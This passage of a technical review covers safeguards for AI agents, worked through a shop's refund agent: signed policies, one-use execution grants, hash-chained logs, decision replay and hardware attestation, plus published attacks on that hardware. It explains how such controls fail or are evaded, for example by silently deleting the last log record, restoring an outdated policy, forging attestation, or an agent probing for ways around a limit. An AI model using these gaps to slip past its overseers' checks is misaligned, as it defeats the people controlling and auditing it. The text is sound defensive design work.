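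Such a module protects the key from copying but not from misuse. An intruder who takes over an account that is allowed to request signatures can have the module sign the $20,000 policy without seeing the key. The shop is still better off than if the key had been copied, because it can close the account and, if the module keeps a log, find out how many signatures the intruder obtained. The module has no record of signatures made with a copied key, which the thief can use anywhere.

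In Google's design, each agent has its own account with permission to sign. This is suitable for signing records of what the agent did, but if the agent had the same permission on the policy key, it could approve its own limits.

### Signed rules in designs for AI agents

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a service that decides whether an agent may take an action. It combines verdicts from three sources: the access rights the owner has delegated to the agent, a signed set of the owner's rules called a constitution, and a description of what each action does on the target site. The strictest verdict prevails. The service retrieves each constitution by its hash. Constitutions have version numbers and never change after signing, so the owner signs a new one to lower a limit.

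An agent that runs on a schedule may have nobody present to authorize it again when its owner changes the constitution. AgentBound therefore looks up the current constitution before each cycle of work and puts its hash in a short-lived credential for that cycle. The owner's changes take effect at the next cycle, so an agent that runs weekly could operate under an old limit for days.

The hash identifies a constitution but doesn't show that it is the latest version. If an intruder made the lookup return the hash of an older version, the credential would point to rules that are genuine and signed but outdated. Kaul and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the signing keys and policy registries are uncompromised.

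Kaptein and colleagues hash the agent instead of its policy. When the shop registers an agent, the policy engine records a hash of the agent's definition, which includes its prompts and tools. The engine computes the hash again at the start of each task, and a mismatch counts as a violation. Suppose the shop approved its refund agent when the agent's only tool was a refund form. If a developer later gives it a command line, the agent can't start another task until someone registers the new version.

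A comparison at the start of a task can't detect changes the agent makes to itself during the task. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to run code may also act where the engine can't observe it. The register also needs protection, since anyone who can write to it can record the altered agent's hash as the correct one.

Wu and colleagues take a different approach, which limits what a change of policy can do. Their specification, EBL-Core, has a root policy *K* and an operational policy *P*, and an action needs the permission of both. Either policy can also impose obligations, which are demands for evidence such as a record of a manager's approval. The operational policy may add obligations, but it may not remove, weaken, rename or reinterpret those in the root policy. If Allow(*K*, *P*) is the set of actions that the two policies permit together, and ∅ is an empty operational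 policy, then

Allow(*K*, *P*) ⊆ Allow(*K*, ∅).

Wu and colleagues call this property root-policy dominance. It holds because every action in the first set has passed the root policy's rules and obligations, which are the only policy tests for the second set.

This would reduce the damage to the shop from a stolen key, if different keys sign the two policies. If the root policy requires an employee's approval above $200, a thief with only the operational key can block refunds but can't raise that limit. Restoring an old operational policy can't raise it either. But the protection covers only what the shop has put in the root policy. In Wu and colleagues' example, a payment system's root policy sets a limit of 10,000 units, and its operational policy lowers the limit to 9,000 and requires approval from a quorum. Replacing that operational policy with an empty one would restore the higher limit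 and remove the quorum requirement.

Very little of this has experimental support:

| Design or product | What exists | What is only specified, assumed or left to others |
|---|---|---|
| The Update Framework | A specification and a reference implementation | Delivery of the first root keys; the response to a failed update |
| Open Policy Agent | Released software that signs and verifies bundles | Version and expiry checks, which the example signature doesn't support |
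| Google's returns agent | Published code with a simulated key | Custody of the key in a hardware module |
| AgentBound | A design and a plan for a benchmark | The whole system; Kaul and colleagues promise code and results later |
| Kaptein and colleagues | A conceptual framework, and a product from two of the authors' company, described without measurements | Any test of the hash comparison |
| Wu and colleagues | A small prototype for one kind of money transfer | Protection of keys; administration of the root policy |

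Wu and colleagues' prototype gave the expected result in all 34 prepared cases and in 15 further checks, which included presenting a permission after the policy version had changed. They say a full set of tests should include an attempt to delete a root obligation, but they don't report a separate result for that test. Their argument for root-policy dominance is a proof sketch that no proof assistant has checked.

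### A valid signature on a mistaken policy

Suppose the manager means to lower the limit from $200 to $150 but types 1500. A colleague glances at the change and adds the second signature. Version 8 is genuine, current, properly authorized and meant for the live gateway, so every component loads it and starts approving refunds of up to $1,500. The signatures show who approved the policy, but not whether they intended that limit. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound's protection likewise depends on how well owners write the constitutions.

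The safeguards against intruders also make this mistake slower to correct. Each component now accepts only version 8 or later, so it rejects version 7, even though version 7 was safer. The shop has to prepare version 9 and get two managers to sign it. Until then, the $1,500 limit stays in force unless someone stops refunds altogether.

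## Binding verdicts to actions and keeping records that reveal tampering

A decision component can apply the right policy correctly and still authorize the wrong payment, because time passes between its verdict and the payment. In that time someone can alter the proposal, the facts can change, or the shop can issue a new policy. The gateway therefore needs to confirm that the payment it is about to make is the one the component judged. The shop also needs trustworthy records, since some bad payments will probably get through anyway.

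### The gap between check and use

Security specialists call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents as a case where an attacker or an unrelated process changes something after an agent reads or validates it in one step and before the agent acts on it in the next. The paper's benchmark leaves out tasks with a single tool call, because the fault needs a check and a later use. But a refund made with one tool call still has both steps when a separate component checks it and a gateway then pays it.

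Slow language models widen the gap between checking and acting. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser, where the model may need several seconds to interpret a page and choose an action. If the page changes in that time, the agent's click lands on the new page. The paper attributes this fault to the lack of an atomic operation, which would check and act in one indivisible step.

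A rule-based decider returns a verdict in microseconds, but waiting for a person can lengthen the gap to hours. Suppose an employee approves a $350 refund at nine in the morning, and at noon the customer's bank reverses the original charge. If the gateway pays the refund that afternoon, the customer gets the money twice.

### A grant for one refund

Wu and colleagues address the gap with an execution grant, a permission to carry out one exact action once. EBL-Core separates the grant from a record called an execution release contract, which fixes what the component decided, on which inputs, and for how long the decision holds. The contract does not itself permit the action, and a program issues the grant only after verifying a contract whose decision is "allow".

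The shop could combine the two in one signed message. For a $149 refund on a keyboard that cost $149, a simplified version might look like this:

| Field | Value | What makes the gateway's check fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | SHA-256 hash of "refund, order 5512, 14,900 US cents, original card" | Someone changes the amount to $1,490 |
| Policy version | 7 | The shop has since issued version 8 |
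| Facts hash | Hash of "price 14,900 cents, already refunded 0" | Another refund on the order has gone through |
| Valid | 10:00 to 10:05 | The gateway receives the grant at 10:06 |
| Grant number | 8841 | The gateway has already paid on this grant |
| Signature | Made with the decision component's private key | Someone edits any field above |

If someone raises the amount, the altered payment's hash won't match the one the gateway finds in the grant, and writing the new hash into the grant would break the signature. If someone presents the unaltered grant a second time, the action hash still matches, but the grant number is meant to stop the payment. If the policy has changed, the gateway requests a new verdict, since version 8 may allow the refund too.

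The grant can't outlast anything the decision relied on. If the refund depended on an employee's approval that expires at 10:03, the grant must expire by then.

The action hash protects only the fields included in it. If the shop left the currency out of the hashed text, an attacker could change 14,900 US cents to 14,900 British pence and the hash would still match. Wu and colleagues therefore require a list of every field that can affect the action. In their example of a digital currency transfer, the grant fixes the recipient, amount, payment network and maximum fee, so changing the recipient from Alice to Bob invalidates it. They acknowledge that no list is guaranteed to cover unforeseen effects.

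### Spending a grant only once

A unique number does not by itself prevent a grant from being reused. If two gateways receive grant 8841 at the same moment, each can look up the number, find it unused and pay. Wu and colleagues require a single authoritative record of each grant's state. A grant starts as "issued" and can change state only once, to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". Competing requests are handled in a definite order, so only the first can change the grant's state.

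One test sent 32 simultaneous requests to use a single grant, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. In another 100 trials, a request to use the grant raced against a request to revoke it, and no action took effect after a revocation. The grants were in the memory of a single program, which used a lock to admit one request at a time, and the action was a harmless test effect. The tests therefore support the logic of the design but provide little evidence about grants spread over several servers.

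The check, the change of state and the payment have to happen as one indivisible step, which is harder with real payments than with store credit. Checking at the last moment and then paying separately shortens the gap between the two but doesn't remove it. If the refund is store credit in the shop's own database, the database can confirm that the grant is unused and the policy version hasn't changed, and add the credit in the same step.

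A refund through an outside bank doesn't allow this. If the gateway marks the grant as consumed and then crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing. If it pays first and crashes before marking the grant, it may pay again after restarting. One remedy is to send the grant number with the payment, provided the bank's system rejects any number it has already paid.

### The cost of strict matching

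EBL-Core requires the policy version to match exactly, so each new version cancels every unused grant, even if the only change was to raise a limit. This is safe, but it can hold up legitimate work.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) measured both effects in systems of several cooperating agents. When agents worked from a stored copy of the policy, they took an action that the current policy forbade in 50% of evaluations. When they reread the policy and a gate then checked the version, they took no forbidden actions in 240 evaluations, but only 83 of the 120 authorized actions went through. Since half of the 240 evaluations involved authorized actions, the 50% probably reflects the test's design and is weak evidence of how often stored policies cause violations in practice.

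Facts raise the same problem. In Wu and colleagues' transfer example, the recorded facts include a version number for the ledger's state. If unrelated payments also change that number, they will cancel the grant. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares hashing a workflow's whole state with hashing only the facts that bear on the decision. Both methods caught all 15 outdated approvals in a set of constructed cases. In a separate stress test, hashing everything forced 74 repeat decisions, while the narrower hash forced none.

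The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, and they concede that evaluating the policy again before acting could catch many of the same changes. The narrower hash also depends on someone choosing the right facts. If the shop leaves the amount already refunded out of the hash, a grant will remain valid after a change that should have cancelled it.

### Approvals that cover one action

An employee's approval needs the same binding as the component's verdict. If the employee clicks "approve" under a summary in a chat window, the click may not be tied to any particular payment.

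Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email to a press address, the only trace of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no grant for that email. Under a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The firm's own policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends anything. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so the person can approve a batch at once.

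The shop could likewise require each approval to specify the order, the amount and the card, and let the gateway use it only once. Otherwise the agent could use this week's approval of a $350 refund to justify another refund next week. As Zhao points out, no record can show what the employee understood when approving a refund.

### AgentBound's doubly signed receipts

A grant controls what happens next, and a receipt can be used afterwards to explain the decision. Kaul and colleagues designed AgentBound to produce a receipt for every decision. Each receipt contains the proposed action, the identifier of the agent's delegated rights, the version and hash of the owner's constitution, the separate judgments and the final decision. In their example, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. Its delegated rights permit this, but version 3 of the constitution requires a review, so the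 receipt shows "review" as the final decision and lists human approval as an obligation.

The agent signs the receipt first, and AgentBound then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. If someone later changes a refund in the receipt from $149 to $1,490, neither signature will match. An intruder who has stolen only AgentBound's key can't forge a receipt for an action the agent never proposed, because the agent's signature would be missing.

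The second signature helps less if the intruder also controls the agent, which will then sign whatever the intruder wants. An agent could also refuse to sign and leave a decision without a complete receipt, so a gateway that relies on receipts should not pay until it has a complete one. Two valid signatures don't show that the judgments were right or that the payment took place. The design also depends on every receipt reaching a log that reveals tampering.

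### How a hash chain reveals changes

Such a log usually relies on a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service that runs on a different machine from the agent, adds a record for every decision about a tool. If *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i* and H is the hash function, the record's own hash is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ).

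If someone changes the amount in record 2, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 3. If someone deletes record 2, the numbering jumps from 1 to 3, and the hash stored in record 3 doesn't match record 1's hash. In either case, a program that recomputes the chain from the beginning will find the first break.

Computing a hash takes no secret key, so an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can change record 2 and recalculate every later hash, leaving a consistent chain that contains a false record. Signing each record makes this harder, but not for an intruder who controls the decision component and can use its signing key.

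Removing the last record is even easier, because no later record contains its hash and the intruder has nothing to recalculate. If the intruder removes the last of 1,000 records, the other 999 still form a valid chain.

The remedy for both weaknesses is to keep a copy of the latest hash, called the head, where the intruder can't change it. If the outside copy is the hash of record 1,000 and the log ends at record 999, someone has removed a record. *aiAuthZ* lets its operators copy the head to outside storage that accepts additions but not changes.

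### The Five-Plane log test

Tallam tested this remedy in a program that implements the core of the Five-Plane architecture. Each of 2,000 trials deleted one random record from a log. The hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and Tallam attributes every miss to the deletion of the log's last record. When the program also attested the head separately, it detected every deletion.

Simple arithmetic supports that explanation. In a log of *n* records, a random deletion removes the last one with probability 1/*n*, so a bare chain should detect a share of 1 − 1/*n*. For the observed rate,

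1/*n* = 1 − 0.882 = 0.118, which gives *n* ≈ 8.5.

The result fits logs of eight or nine records, for which the expected rates are 87.5% and 88.9%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.7 percentage points over 2,000 trials. Tallam doesn't give the log length alongside the result, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the logs tested, so it doesn't measure how well hash chains work in general. The same test on logs of 1,000 records would have detected about 99.9% of deletions, although the chain would still have missed every deletion of the last record. Attackers also choose which records to delete. Someone who wants to hide the latest refund will remove the last record every time, and a hash chain alone will never reveal it.

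Perfect detection also depends on when the program attests the head. If the shop copies the head to outside storage once an hour, an intruder can remove records written since the last copy and go undetected. With 1,000 refunds spread evenly over a day, the intruder could remove up to about 42 records this way. Copying the head after every record would make these removals detectable, but each refund might then have to wait for the outside storage.

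Who keeps the copy also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when the organization running the agents also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust that organization. The paper proposes recording hashes on a blockchain and mentions timestamping services and public logs as alternatives. A shop that mainly fears intruders could use a storage account that its own servers can't alter. A regulator who doubts the shop's honesty would want someone else to hold the head.

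### Events that never reach the log

A chain protects only the records added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that also uses a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If a corrupted decision component allows a refund and writes nothing, the chain stays intact but has no record of the refund.

The gateway can prevent some omissions by refusing to pay until it receives confirmation that the record is in the log. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) similarly treats missing evidence as a failure of authorization. It also recommends recording refusals, which would let the shop notice an agent that has tried 50 ways around a limit.

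To find the remaining omissions, the shop has to compare its log with a record that neither the agent nor the decision component writes. Zhao's example uses the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The shop could use its bank statement. A payment with no log entry points to a bypass or a missing record, and a log entry with no payment points to a false record or a failed payment. The bank statement won't reveal improper store credit, because the bank never handles it.

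Zhao's method also shows that a claim such as "a person approved every external email" is easier to disprove than to support. One email without a grant contradicts it, provided the server's log of grants is complete for the period. Supporting it requires evidence that the records cover every email and that a person approved each one. For another email in the example, the agent's log named no grant and the server had lost its log for that hour, so Zhao classes the email as undecidable.

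### Replaying decisions to expose a corrupted decider

To safeguard the reasoning plane, Tallam proposes rerunning decisions, and records that survive tampering make this possible. For a rule-based decider, an independent program can rerun decisions from the recorded inputs and policy version.

Suppose a corrupted component allows a $400 refund on a $350 order under version 7 of the policy. The replay program loads version 7, applies it to the recorded amounts and gets "deny". The mismatch with the recorded "allow" exposes the fault, even though the chain is intact and every signature is valid. At the speeds Tallam measured, replaying a day of 1,000 decisions would take about 15 milliseconds of computing time.

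Replay moves no money, so the shop can also use it to test a new policy. *Faramesh* describes running past proposals through different rules to see which verdicts would change. Before lowering its limit from $200 to $150, the shop could find out how many of last month's refunds would have needed an employee's approval.

Replay can expose a corrupted decider only if the recorded inputs are complete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) shows that a single missing field can make it impossible to tell from the record whether an action complied with a policy. The log needs the price, the sum already refunded, any approval and the time of the decision, but not a description of the whole outside world. If the decider reads a clock and doesn't record the reading, even a correct replay may give a different verdict. Privacy rules can conflict with the need to keep complete inputs. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted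 contents of old records while keeping the chain valid, but an auditor then can't recompute any decision whose inputs were erased.

Replay can't detect a false entry in the log, such as the $5,000 price for the headphones, so entries must also be checkable against a source outside the decider. The order database could sign each price it supplies or keep its own log of them. The outside copy of the log's head is just as necessary, because without it the decider could rewrite the log before anyone replays it.

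Finally, the replay program must be trustworthy and reasonably independent. If it runs on the same server as the decider, or gets its updates from the same compromised supplier, an intruder may corrupt both. Wu and colleagues' separate verifier uses the same code as the decision program to put inputs into standard form, so a fault in that code could mislead both. A disagreement doesn't always indicate an attack. During development, the team's two programs rejected a transfer with an empty target for different reasons, one treating it as malformed and the other as inconsistent with the original request. The team fixed this by making both programs follow the written specification.

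If the shop replays its log every night, a corrupted component can approve improper refunds all day, because replay comes after payment. An hourly replay would limit the exposure to about 42 conversations at the shop's usual pace, though an attacker who knows the schedule could send far more requests in that hour. The gateway could also wait for the replay before each payment, but the replay program would then be a second decider, and refunds would stop whenever it failed.

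## Hardware roots of trust, their prototypes and the attacks on them

An intruder who controls the operating system can tamper with any program added to check the replay program, so that program would need checking too. Designers usually solve this with a root of trust, a component that they assume behaves correctly and use as the basis for trusting the rest of the system. It is normally hardware, because an intruder who has taken over a server's software still can't rewrite its circuits. A root of trust can give the shop evidence of which program is deciding refunds, and it can keep keys away from any other program.

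### Measured boot

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or a protected part of a larger one, that stores keys and a set of registers. Software can't write a value of its own choice into these registers. It can only extend a register by giving the chip a new measurement, which is the hash of a program or configuration at the moment it loads. If the register holds *R* and the measurement is *m*, the chip replaces *R* with

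*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The registers that record start-up return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

The shop's server fills such a register as it starts:

1. A short piece of start-up code, which the machine's maker has protected against change, hashes the firmware, extends the register with that hash and starts the firmware.
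2. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.
3. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel.
4. The kernel, if the shop has configured it to, does the same for the decision component.

Each program's hash goes into the register before the program runs, so an altered program can't prevent its own measurement. An altered boot loader could report a false hash for the kernel, but the register already contains the boot loader's hash.

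A toy rule shows how one early change affects the result. The register starts at 0, and each extension multiplies the old value by three, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Program loaded | Normal measurement | Register | Measurement with an altered boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Boot loader | 42 | 93 | 43 | 94 |
| Kernel | 8 | 87 | 8 | 90 |
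| Decision component | 25 | 86 | 25 | 95 |

The kernel and the decision component are the same in both cases, but the register ends at 95 instead of 86 because each value depends on all the earlier ones. An intruder can easily cheat this toy rule by reporting 16 instead of 25 as the last measurement, which brings the register back to 86. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that does this.

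The register's final value alone doesn't show what loaded, so the machine also keeps a list of the measurements in ordinary memory. Anyone can recompute the value from the list and compare it with the register. The measurements form a hash chain, as in a tamper-evident log, and the head of the chain is stored in a chip that the intruder can't rewrite. The TPM can also sign the register's value together with a random number chosen by whoever requests the signature, so an intruder can't pass off an old signed value as current.

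Measured boot records what starts but doesn't stop anything. Verified boot, which many manufacturers call Secure Boot, makes each stage check the next one's signature and refuse to start it if the signature is invalid. If an intruder installs an unsigned boot loader, verified boot halts the server. Measured boot lets the loader start and records an unfamiliar value in the register, which helps only if someone compares that value with the expected one. If the intruder instead installs an old boot loader with a valid signature and a known flaw, verified boot starts it unless somebody has revoked that version, while measured boot records a value that differs from the current version's. A server can use both methods so that each covers the other's weaknesses.

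### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A TPM doesn't protect a program after it loads. Anyone with full control of the operating system can still change the decision component in memory, so the whole operating system stays in the trusted computing base.

In a trusted execution environment, the processor isolates a region of code and data even from the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), the hardware should check the code before it runs, keep the host out of the environment's memory, protect the channels that bring in data, and encrypt stored data so that only the environment can read it back.

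The products differ in how much they protect. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) can protect a single program in an area called an enclave, while Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Putting the shop's decision component in a protected virtual machine is easier because the program needs few changes, but the trusted computing base then includes the virtual machine's operating system again.

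Isolation is of little use to a distant party who can't tell whether it is switched on. Remote attestation provides the evidence. RFC 9334, an architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, divides the work among an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a relying party, which acts on the result. In the shop, it might go as follows:

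1. The gateway, as relying party, sends a fresh random number to the server that runs the decision component, which is the attester.
2. The server's processor signs a report containing the random number and the measurement of the software in the protected environment.
3. A verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor, by following a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. It also checks the random number and looks for the measurement on a list of approved versions.
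4. The gateway accepts verdicts from that server only if the verifier reports success.

The verifier belongs to the trusted computing base, since anyone who can add a hash to its approved list can get any program accepted. The list must also be current. If a faulty version of the decision component stays on the list after the shop fixes the fault, an intruder can reinstall that version and still pass verification. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* mentions this dependence on a current list, as well as on the particular hardware and the manufacturer's attestation service.

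### Releasing credentials only to the right program

The gateway could ignore a failed attestation by mistake or because someone has changed a setting. A stronger design uses a separate key service, which holds the secrets needed to act and releases them only to a program whose measurement is on the approved list, so the action is impossible without a successful attestation.

The key service releases two secrets this way, the payment credentials to the shop's gateway and the private key that signs verdicts to its decision component. Suppose an intruder replaces the decision component with a program that allows everything. The substitute has a different measurement, so the key service withholds the signing key. The substitute can return "allow" for a $400 refund on a $350 order, but it can't sign the verdict, so the gateway doesn't pay. The intruder can stop refunds this way but can't steal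 money through them. If one program both decided and paid, the key service would release the payment credentials to that program and withhold them from a substitute, which then couldn't pay.

A TPM can do something similar without a network. It encrypts, or seals, a secret so that the secret can be recovered only while the registers hold a chosen value. But a firmware update changes the registers and locks the decision component out of its key, unless the shop has sealed another copy for the new value. Sealing also doesn't show whether data is current, so it doesn't stop an intruder from restoring yesterday's refund totals.

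Many companies already use a weaker form of this arrangement. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed about 80 sources on how to identify agents and judged SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, the most mature option for authentication. An issuing service checks properties of the requesting process and then gives it a short-lived certificate. HashiCorp's Vault, a product that stores secrets, has accepted these identities since version 1.21. Otsuka and colleagues warn that the certificate authenticates "the container and not the content", so it doesn't guarantee what the program will do next. If the issuing service relies on the operating system to describe the process, an intruder who controls the operating system can supply a false description.

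Hardware evidence can fail at the same point, when the secret is sent. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for secure web connections. A client can verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. In the shop's case, the key service could check a genuine decision component and then send the signing key to the intruder. The evidence identifies the software that is running but not the machine receiving the key, so the key service would probably need to identify the machine as well.

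### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* tests attestation on working agents. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs and sometimes tool calls, and a developer may advertise one but skip or alter it. Users can't inspect a remote agent to check this, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts.

The solution is to measure the guardrail and keep the agent private. The developer puts an open-source wrapper in a trusted execution environment. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. The hardware measures the wrapper as it loads, and the developer loads the private agent into it only after that measurement.

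For an input *x* and a response *r*, the wrapper obtains a signed document containing the measurement *m* and the value *d* = H(*x*, *r*). A user who receives the document checks that the signature traces back to the hardware platform, that *m* matches the measurement they can compute from the published code, and that *d* matches the hash of the input and response they saw. The last check stops a developer from attaching a genuine document to a different response.

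The experiment ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The trusted execution environment was Nitro Enclaves, a service from AWS, so the developer and the user both have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What the researchers changed | What revealed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement differed | 10 of 10 |
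| A random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | The hash of input and response differed | 100 of 100 |

Hash functions and signatures should catch every change of this kind, so the tests mostly show that the team connected the parts correctly. They don't test the hardware or include an attempt to get past an unaltered wrapper.

The protected environment made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. With Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, the check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and the agent took 2.8 seconds to respond instead of 2.1. The paper's average slowdown of 34% matches these two measurements, but the average is 30% when the two from a fact-checking guardrail are included. Response times varied widely, so the exact percentages mean little. Each signed document took another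 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check.

That delay is small for a chatbot but large for a rule-based decider, which can return a decision in 15 microseconds. But the shop wouldn't need a new attestation for every refund. It could attest the decision component once, release the signing key to it, and rely on ordinary signatures after that.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that can run the agent, mainly because Nitro Enclaves keeps the guardrail's entire software environment in memory, which requires a larger machine. The larger server costs $4.61 a day, which is less than half a cent for each of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations if one server can handle them.

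The paper warns against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. A guardrail can run exactly as published and still make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 detected only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and search for wording that gets past it. The paper's example is a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside deliberately misleading advice.

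The wrapper has two weaknesses. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, and the paper suggests letting the developer load only prompts that can't execute. The test setup also called Llama Guard 3 through an outside company's service, so the measurement covers the code that sends the request but not the model that classifies the content. Users have to decide whether to trust that company.

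### Other designs for agents

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes how an agent can present valid software credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with. One hardware remedy it describes is the Trusted Agent Platform, which places several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity, so that a relying party can check the whole group at once. But only the software inside the virtual machine separates these agents, so the hardware won't protect a decision component from an agent it governs in the same virtual machine.

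*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks an agent again before each run, which the hardware designs usually don't do. Just before calling the agent's model, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses to continue if anything differs. This would catch a developer who quietly replaced the refund tool between two runs. The prototype is a simulation. It makes the comparisons in the same process as the rest of the monitor, produces no signed report, and doesn't measure the program files or the host. If the request goes on to agents in another office or organization, the monitor doesn't check those agents.

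Of these, only Proof-of-Guardrail reports measurements of a system that uses real attestation hardware. It protects a guardrail that judges text, but its design would also let a developer put the shop's rule evaluator in the same wrapper.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that these designs assume is secure. Many of the attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors protect memory. Early SGX processors for personal computers could detect altered or replayed data in protected memory, but they could protect only a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte by moving to a simpler form of encryption. The same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted value, so someone watching the memory can recognize repetitions. The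 processor also can't detect when someone replaces an encrypted value with an older one.

The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, made a memory module appear larger than it was, which let an attacker overwrite protected memory. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers said that less than $10 of equipment let them fake attestation reports and insert a backdoor into any virtual machine protected by AMD's technology. The attack had much less effect on Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could observe write patterns there but not corrupt or replay data. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and announced firmware updates in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. Attestation reports from updated machines include a flag showing that the processor has checked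 for the false addresses used in the attack since its last restart.

The Battering RAM attack showed the limits of a start-up check. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. According to the researchers' account on a website quoted by The Hacker News (2025), their $50 device behaves normally at start-up, passes every trust check, and later turns malicious. The attacker can then corrupt or replay protected memory. Battering RAM works on machines with DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap, published at about the same time, only reads DDR4 memory traffic, but that is enough to recover the keys SGX uses to sign its attestation reports. Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, put the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000.

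TEE.fail extended this kind of reading to DDR5, the current generation. Earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report for any software, even if it ran unprotected on some other processor. They also took an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in a different computer and passed it off as their own, which matters if the decision component is itself a language model. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

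In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed DDRop, an attack that makes chosen writes to memory disappear (*DDRop*, 2026). The processor then reads and decrypts the old contents without detecting an error. If the lost write recorded a $175 refund, the order's refund total would still be $0 the next time a customer asked. On Intel TDX, the researchers also took control of a protected virtual machine and forged its attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and describes the effect on AMD's technology as more limited.

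Some attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls a server's hypervisor and start-up firmware can misdirect traffic inside an AMD processor. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD's stated threat model treats both the hypervisor and this firmware as untrusted, so the attack defeats protection that AMD claimed to provide.

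| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | Physical access, or high software privileges on some machines; under $10 | Forged attestation, altered memory | Medium severity; firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; about $50 | Altered or replayed memory | Both: out of scope |
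| WireTap (2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Physical access; up to about $1,000 | Attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the kernel; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD | Both: out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD EPYC, including Zen 5 | Control of the hypervisor and firmware; no special equipment | Forged attestation, altered memory | Accepted as a vulnerability; firmware updates |
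| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software; under $200 | Forged attestation on TDX; less on AMD | Both: out of scope |

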